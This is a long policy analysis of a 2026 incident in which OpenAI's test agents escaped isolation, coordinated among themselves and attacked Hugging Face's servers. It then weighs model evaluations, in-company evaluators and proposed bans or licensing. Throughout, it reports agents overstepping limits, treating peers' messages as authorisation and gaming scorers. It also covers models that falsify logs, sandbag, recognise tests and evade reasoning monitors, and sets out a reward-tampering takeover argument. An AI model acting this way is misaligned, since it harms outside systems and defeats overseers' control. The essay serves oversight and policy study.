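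OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

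Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The two investigations differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI stresses that agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had already obtained the flags by cheating and expected the scorer to notice the cheating. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

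Of the 533 agents that METR counted as established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused. One agent stopped because it was not supposed to harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. A rule that only tells an agent to ask first can fail if the agent accepts permission from other agents.

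### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this, as its own reports show.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet; around then, a team noticed this and saw an agent using an earlier message board | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
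| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and traced the attack to its agents |

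Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

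The proportionality test makes the fault easier to see. Measuring a model's full hacking ability is a legitimate aim, and refusals would distort the measurement, so OpenAI had a reason to turn off the filters that block dangerous requests. That aim did not justify running the tests without monitoring, because software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not weaken the agent. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

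A review tied to release would have missed all of this because the main model was for internal research only. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level, and in July OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. The federal framework for new models appears to leave the same gap.

OpenAI has since closed part of the gap with its own rules. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the 27 June alert might well have ended the run, because the alarm was real and staff had traced its source, although OpenAI decides which alerts count as severe.

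### What METR was allowed to investigate

METR's report is the best outside evidence about the breach. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators while its own inquiry was still running. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company's offices. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

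OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it handled the warnings or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the main model themselves.

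The outside report therefore gives much stronger evidence about what the agents did than about what the company did. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decision not to stop the run on 27 June.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber tests, after a misconfiguration left a third party's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. An OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The people who ran the portal had no part in OpenAI's decision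 about what its agents could reach. The Australian government learned of the break-in only months later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed it in September.

### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI measures whether a model could cause severe harm and assigns it a level. It may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level may also be released with such safeguards, but it needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

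For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, studies the evidence and recommends safeguards. Under the framework's April 2025 text, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board of directors, which has a safety and security committee, can reverse that decision. The framework lets no one outside OpenAI overrule it. A government could still intervene under other laws, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June. OpenAI had already staged the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

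Astra went through this process in under a month. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and cited that finding and the breach as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released the model two days later.

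OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents substantial evidence that Astra can attack software. The model scored 100% on a public test of building attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking the new test. It also broke out of a well-protected web browser while working with experts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation by the security company Irregular, was more cautious. It found a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own classification was at least as strict as Irregular's evidence would have supported.

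OpenAI then restricted what Astra would do for most customers. In tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to get it to do forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters are meant to catch requests that get through. OpenAI initially allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend this access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

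Monitors also watch what the model does and can halt a task midway. A ChatGPT user may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through a company's own software stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that false alarms could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Businesses that rely on overnight agents would bear some of the burden of these interruptions.

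### Did Astra stay within its limits?

OpenAI had learned from the events of July that a model's willingness to leave its task mattered as much as its skill. It built an evaluation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks that deliberately gave agents a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI announced these rates without the number of tests. If Astra was tested 50 times, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% under the 3/*n* rule from the driverless car cases.

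Another simulation used more than 54,000 office and programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. In one case, Astra took a password-like credential and used it to read colleagues' messages. In another, it changed a script to get round a safeguard. Astra's rate was about one in 1,600 tasks, so a customer running 10,000 similar tasks a day might see about six such events daily, if real use resembled the simulation and the monitors missed nothing. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card, its public safety report, that evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) limits what these results prove.

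The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before release and got a less reassuring result. It placed the model in a simulated environment with no access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. In some runs, Astra then attacked software that was not part of the test. It used invented identities to win a developer's trust and got harmful code accepted into a shared project. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

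Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague instructions may explain some of the attacks but not all of them.

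OpenAI's test found Astra much better behaved than Sol, and AISI's found it much worse. Both results may be right, because the tests gave the models different incentives to misbehave. The share of completed attacks also depends on skill, since a model that tries just as often but hacks less well will complete fewer. But skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a wider range of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate, including posting comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

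The test cannot show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Customers' versions have the filters OpenAI designed to block this conduct, and the simulated world may have looked artificial enough to make the conduct more or less likely. But the results do show that the model can and will leave its assigned task under some conditions, so customers depend on the controls around it. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning under adversarial conditions.

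AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. The institute has no power to delay a model's release, and customers who started using Astra on the first day did so without its results.

### The version that OpenAI held back

On the day of the AISI report, news came that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico also links the suspension to fears that existing protections would not be enough for future models.

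OpenAI probably released Astra despite its Critical level because its own tests indicated that the model respected limits and that the safeguards would catch most of the cases where it did not. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not respect limits. If so, OpenAI based its decision on its judgement of the model's behaviour rather than on the capability level. That is sensible, since a highly skilled model that respects limits may be safer than a slightly less skilled one that ignores them.

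Outsiders have a system card, results from AISI and Irregular, and a product that anyone can test for GPT-6 Astra, but only press reports for GPT-6.1 Astra. They cannot tell how often the newer model broke its limits, what rate would have been acceptable, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests. GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% in the British simulation suggests that it might not have passed a strict test. Shelving a release does not stop a company from using the model internally, and the July breach happened during internal use.

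GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November. OpenAI says it applied stricter safeguards against giving higher-risk cyber help and required additional security review for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. These measures target customers who misuse the model. They do not answer the question GPT-6.1 Astra raised of whether the model would exceed its authority when the customer had asked for nothing harmful.

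AISI tested a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest exercise, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. Real companies would be harder to attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats, including disabled safeguards, no human defenders, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

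Once every new model passes a test, reviewers can no longer use it to tell which models are more dangerous, and replacing it may take months.

### Reviewing before training

Two proposals would move review to a point before release. Under the first, a developer would have to write a safety case, explaining why a large training run is safe, before starting it. AISI's definition of a safety case covers training as well as deployment. A reviewer could then challenge the argument while changes are still easy to make. The Pentagon's review before formal development has the same advantage.

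Applied to the models behind the July breach, a safety case might have contained claims like these.

| Claim | Test of the claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training cannot reach the internet | A separate team tries to get out | OpenAI had tested its isolation, but agents got out in May and again in July |
| Agents on different tasks cannot work together | Staff search shared services for messages | Agents began leaving notes on 12 May |
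| Staff will stop a run that goes wrong | Managers stage a fake escape and time the response | Staff let the run continue on 27 June |

A reviewer would probably have accepted the first claim, since OpenAI had checked its isolation and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The third claim was easier to disprove in advance, because testers can stage an escape without finding an unknown flaw. A safety case also shows which facts would invalidate it. Once agents reached the internet on 26 May, the first claim was false. A rule that suspends the run when a claim fails would have given OpenAI more than six weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face.

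The word "training" could make such a rule too narrow. The early warnings came from training runs, but the attack came from a test, and a company could follow a rule about training while running its riskiest tests without a safety case. The rule should cover any use of a highly capable model with tools, no matter how few employees have access to the model. Writing a separate safety case for every small experiment would be disproportionate, so a company could write one for a class of experiments and revise it when the model, the isolation or the tools change.

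As of December 2026, safety cases before large training runs remain a proposal. AISI has published templates and examples for parts of the argument, and in October it set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. OpenAI took a step toward this in August, when it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It restarted the run on 28 August without first having to persuade anyone outside the company, and announced the restart in one sentence of a longer post.

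### Evaluators inside the company

The second proposal would place outside evaluators inside companies, with continuing access to models, logs and staff. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this and committed his company to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Both promises are voluntary, so either company could narrow the evaluators' access or end it. The nearest firm deadline is the end of December, by which time signatories of the White House Accord must hire external auditors. Auditors who check controls at intervals would see less than evaluators with continuing access.

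METR's visit to OpenAI was a useful test of the idea. Three researchers learned a great deal in six days, but they needed more data than OpenAI first provided, and the company had to invite them back twice. They also arrived after the damage was done. An evaluator already at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the run was continuing, and might have known that another team had seen similar conduct a month earlier.

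For such questions to matter, evaluators would need three things that METR lacked:

- access to safety alerts as they arrive, including those from tests of models that the company does not plan to release;
- the right to report a serious danger to a government body without the company's permission;
- control over what they publish, apart from details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

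Evaluators would also need a way to stay independent. An evaluator who spends a year among a company's engineers may come to share their view of which risks are normal, and a company can favour evaluators who cause little trouble. Rotating the staff and paying them from a common fund would help with both problems. Access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who can see a model's weights or security records is another person a spy might bribe.

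### Should companies review themselves?

Companies have advantages as reviewers. They can test a model every day of its development, while AISI gets a copy near the end. They know how it was trained and can change it when they find a fault. OpenAI's review process also led it to act against its commercial interest when it paused training, gave Astra its most serious label and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its August reports contain embarrassing details that no outsider would otherwise have found.

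Outside reviewers can fail too. AISI disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs during one of its own cyber exercises. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A reviewer that runs dangerous agents therefore needs the same isolation and monitoring as the developer.

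The case against relying on self-review is stronger, mainly because of what happened between May and July. OpenAI's staff had the evidence and the power to stop the tests but let them continue. The company had good engineers, and some of its monitoring worked. But the people who saw the warnings did not all know what the others had seen, and none of them had to explain the decision to anyone outside the company. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first.

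OpenAI also writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and sells the product. Its framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and meets certain other conditions. The company would be making that judgement when it had most to lose by waiting. In a simulation, AISI found conduct in Astra that OpenAI's own trap had not provoked, which is a good reason to have tests that the developer did not design.

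The most proportionate arrangement would probably let companies do their own testing but not control who learns of a serious failure. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. This would be far less burdensome than outside approval of every training run, and most runs would never trigger an investigation. METR admits in its own report that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, its investigators kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. If the law required companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, the investigators would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

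## The proposal to forbid agents that cannot be tested safely

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra were informative because the model misbehaved in them. If Astra had behaved perfectly, the institute could not have told whether the model was safe or had recognised the simulation. In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* that nobody knows how to solve this problem for some future agents, and that governments should ban companies from building such agents.

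### Why a dangerous agent could pass its tests

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* concerns long-term planning agents, which developers design to produce plans and to prefer whichever should best serve a given goal over a long period. An agent built to maximise a company's profits over ten years would qualify, but the shop's refund agent would not, because it finishes each claim in minutes. The main example in current research is a system trained over long periods by reinforcement learning, which gives the system a numerical reward for good results and adjusts it to earn more.

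Cohen, the lead author, set out the reasoning in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be very good at maximising its reward.
2. People control the computers that record the reward. An agent that took control of them could set its reward to the maximum, and would then gain by removing anyone who might interfere.
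3. An agent capable of this could also work out when it was being tested. Developers will not release an agent that fails, so it would do better in the long run by behaving well until release.
4. A test that offers a real chance to escape human control is unsafe, because the agent may take it. A test that only simulates the chance is uninformative if the agent sees through it.
5. Nobody knows how to build an agent that could escape human control but would decline to.

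The second step rests on assumptions from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and testing this must not require an extremely large sacrifice. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen does not claim that companies will build agents that meet these conditions, and he accepts that some long-term planners would in theory be magnificent.

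Testers could try to trick an agent into believing that a simulation is real. Cohen expects this to work until an agent sees through the trick. Testers would then have learned nothing about that first agent from years of successful experiments on weaker ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in ten has a hidden aim, and that a test exposes such an agent 95% of the time if it does not realise it is being tested. If these agents never recognise tests, an agent that passes has about a 0.6% chance of having a hidden aim. If they recognise 90% of tests and behave well in them, a pass lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.1%. If recognition varied at random from test to test, fifty tests would expose nearly all the agents with hidden aims. But a cautious agent could behave well whenever a test seemed possible, and then fifty passes might provide little more evidence than one.

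### What governments would forbid

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, quotes the central demand that developers not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Officials would have to act before the agent existed, so they could not judge it by its behaviour. Cohen suggests they list abilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimate the computing power and kind of training needed to produce them. The law would forbid anyone to train a long-term planner above that level of computing power. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt. Treaties with verification could extend the ban abroad, and export controls on hardware could help where treaties were unlikely to work. Governments would relax the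 ban once researchers could show that such an agent would be safe.

Requiring prior approval would currently have the same effect as a ban on these agents, because an applicant would have no valid test to offer. Systems outside the ban could still need a licence, as some bills in Congress would require.

### A ban based on autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news, and sorted them under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. They then judged how the risks and benefits change over five levels of agent, from programs where the model's output has no effect on what happens next to those where the model writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance.

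Risks to privacy, safety and security grow at each step as users give up control. Below the top level of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

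| | Cohen and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a ban | No test of the agent is both safe and informative | Risks to people rise with autonomy |
| A weak agent that runs any code it writes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A highly capable long-term planner that can use only its developer's tools | Forbidden | Allowed |
| When the ban could end | When researchers can verify that such agents are safe | No end proposed; people should always keep some control |

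The argument from autonomy applies to agents that companies can already build, and it doesn't depend on the agents having hidden aims. But Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how fast the risks rise with autonomy or how large they are, and they find that some benefits, such as efficiency, can rise too, so their analysis is not enough to justify a ban. The case for a ban is stronger on the third question of the proportionality test, whether something less harmful would do, because they see no clear benefit in full autonomy and think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

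Their boundary also depends on whether the limits hold. OpenAI's July agents had limits on paper, and hundreds of them broke out.

### How well models recognise tests

Cohen's argument depends on agents being able to recognise when they are being tested. There was little systematic evidence on whether they can when he and his co-authors published the argument, but there is now a good deal.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but still got about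 one pair in nine wrong.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. However, the models may not have answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic. The style of the model that produced a conversation also affected the answers.

A second method examines the model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. The classifier separated test prompts from real ones in all six, with a score above 0.7.

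OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often OpenAI's model o3 identified alignment tests as such in its written reasoning. They tracked the model through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The rate rose from 2% of samples at the start to 20.6% at the end, although the model had not trained on such tests. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test.

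In a March 2026 post, OpenAI researchers described a broader habit they call metagaming, or reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. Metagaming increased in tests of both ability and alignment. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the model regularly searched its files for the grading program. METR found a similar preoccupation with the scorer among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

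A comparison of two open models suggests that reinforcement learning can cause the increase. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) notes that the two versions differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. That version mentions being tested roughly twice as often.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, OpenAI and Apollo edited the model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed passages about being tested, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to Hobbhahn. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation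 because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite a study by AISI and the research company Goodfire in which open models mentioned being tested in 3% to 6% of responses, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Even at the top of both ranges, the effect would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point. But the calculation includes only awareness that a model puts into words.

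What models verbalize can change for more than one reason. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of reinforcement learning with the version it released after safety training.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Will it falsify logs to avoid a penalty? | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
| Will it deliberately do badly if a high score would block its release? | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |
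| Will it claim to have finished an impossible coding task? | 62.1%, then 58.3% | Not given |

The first row looks like a success, but OpenAI could not say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In the second row, both got worse after safety training.

Company safety reports contain higher figures. Li and colleagues note that in Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5, voiced awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. Opus 4.5 reached a similar level under a different training procedure. Apollo examined Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. According to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but so much voiced awareness that it doubted it could learn much about the model without substantial further experiments. The *International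 AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under Bengio, concludes that reliable testing before deployment has become harder and that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

### Awareness without hidden aims

None of this shows that a model behaves well during tests in order to escape later. A shop assistant who spots a mystery shopper may be extra polite without planning to steal. A model trained on vast amounts of text will often recognise a test because it is tidy, contrived or inconsistent.

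OpenAI's researchers looked for signs of malice in o3 and found none. The model never adopted a villainous persona. In a test of whether it would give a safety board false answers, it reasoned increasingly about graders during training, but its rate of misbehaviour ended about where it began. An agent hiding bad aims from testers should have misbehaved less as it became more aware of being tested. Li and colleagues point out that recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, because a model may conclude that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. This could explain some of Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation.

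The evidence therefore supports part of the case for a ban. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which affects the results, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. Researchers have not shown that any current model conceals a long-term plan, and they know even less about how a future agent able to take over infrastructure would behave. Cohen's conclusion about such an agent rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

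### Resilience instead of prohibition

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should meet catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whichever system caused it. They think drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In a later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that preventing the spread of a technology relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

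Cohen's proposal depends on controlling computing power. If a developer found a way to train a long-term planner with far less of it, the ban would miss that system, and a society that had relied on the ban would be unprepared. Cohen's treaties and verification would only partly help, since inspectors look for large training runs. Resilience would still protect against many harms, as it did when Hugging Face detected the July attack itself.

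But some of the resilience measures assume that people stay in control of AI, according to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Cohen's argument is about agents for which that assumption fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they regard as the median outcome and do not estimate probabilities. A median forecast cannot settle whether to guard against an unlikely disaster. Most people insure their houses, even though most houses never burn down. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but she thinks the more important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

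The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely an unrecoverable loss of control is, and how much harm a mistaken ban would do. Governments could pursue both policies, since the ban would apply only to the few companies able to train such agents. But everyone would lose whatever benefits those agents might have brought.

### Where to draw the line

Cohen admits that his ban would catch some harmless systems, and that computing power is a crude measure. In 2024 he thought the threshold might be above 10³⁰ operations, depending on what happened in the next few years. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵, so such a limit can be written into law. But Cohen's ban would prevent a harmless model just above his threshold from being built, whereas the EU requires only some extra evaluations for a model just above its own.

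*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes a different boundary, based on how far an agent operates on its own, because computing power is a poor guide to risk. That boundary would suit rules about how agents are used, but it would not help an official decide whether to stop a training run, because a company can give a model more autonomy after training it.

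The line between agents and other AI is also unclear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a later paper whose authors include Bengio and Cohen, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories and answer questions without pursuing goals. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that a powerful enough system would probably form theories about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could give rise to something equivalent to lasting goals. The paper also warns that an AI that only imitates people could surpass them, because it can communicate faster and run as many copies, which casts some doubt on Cohen's exemption for imitators.

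Another objection is that today's agents are not the kind the argument describes. Cohen largely agreed in 2024, saying that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. Developers have since made more use of reinforcement learning, and there are signs that it pushes models in the direction he feared. *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model came to favour hints about its reward over direct instructions as this training went on. That is still a long way from pursuing a goal over years. Cohen's ban would probably cover few if any current products, so it would disrupt little now but would also be hard to justify to legislators.

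### Staged use and monitoring

Critics can also argue that a developer does not have to rely on tests, because it can release an agent to a few users, watch what it does and widen access slowly. California treats driverless cars this way, and the approach yields evidence that no simulation can. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of its staff's coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in samples of real traffic. The model did not show in any of the confirmed cases that it knew it was in real use.

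Monitoring has gaps that a capable agent could exploit. An agent that behaves well only when it expects to be checked may misbehave when it concludes that nobody keeps logs, for instance while handling data that a customer has asked not to have stored. It could also wait to misbehave until a set date or until its supervisors are not paying attention. If it stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight, monitors that read its written reasoning would miss those thoughts.

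For most agents these gaps are tolerable. If a payment agent starts cheating after three months, it costs money, but the company can stop it and tighten its limits. Staged use fails only for agents whose first serious failure would leave nobody able to intervene. Those are the agents Cohen would ban, and no public evidence shows that any company has built one.

### Milder alternatives

Cohen has himself proposed a less drastic design. An agent works with one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it earns in the current training episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so the agent would earn no reward from anything it caused outside. The person can then leave with whatever they have learned. A regulator could permit agents like this while banning open-ended ones, which would make the ban narrower and easier to justify.

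Such an agent could not run a shop or trade on a market, because it has no direct contact with the outside world. If only one company adopted the sealed room, it would lose customers to its competitors. In the abstract of a later talk, Cohen accepts that every solution he knows of appears to make a system less capable, and concludes that countries would have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

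Regulators could adopt a smaller rule now. When outside testers report that they could learn little about a model, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6, the company would not be allowed to count the result as a pass. It would have to limit agents built on the model to low autonomy and reversible actions until further experiments produced better evidence. The rule would give companies a reason to build more realistic tests, but also a reason to train models to stop mentioning tests, which would make the reports look better without making the models safer. Hobbhahn fears that any attempt to reduce models' awareness of being tested could have this effect, so the regulator would also need to see how the company had trained the model.

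## Drug-style approval and the licensing bills in Congress

Drug-style approval is a middle course between banning an agent and trusting its developer. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug works and is safe enough. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this and many similar proposals. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models around the same time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Lawmakers then turned to milder rules, under which companies publish their own safety plans. Licensing proposals returned after the incidents of summer 2026, and by early December a Senate bill would have required federal approval before a developer released an advanced model.

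### How a drug wins approval

A company tests a new molecule on animals, then registers it with the FDA before giving it to people. In Phase I, typically 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy, take the drug so that doctors can look for toxic effects. Phases II and III test whether it is safe and works in patients, a few hundred at first and then up to several thousand. The company then sends the FDA a large file of trial results and manufacturing data, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug.

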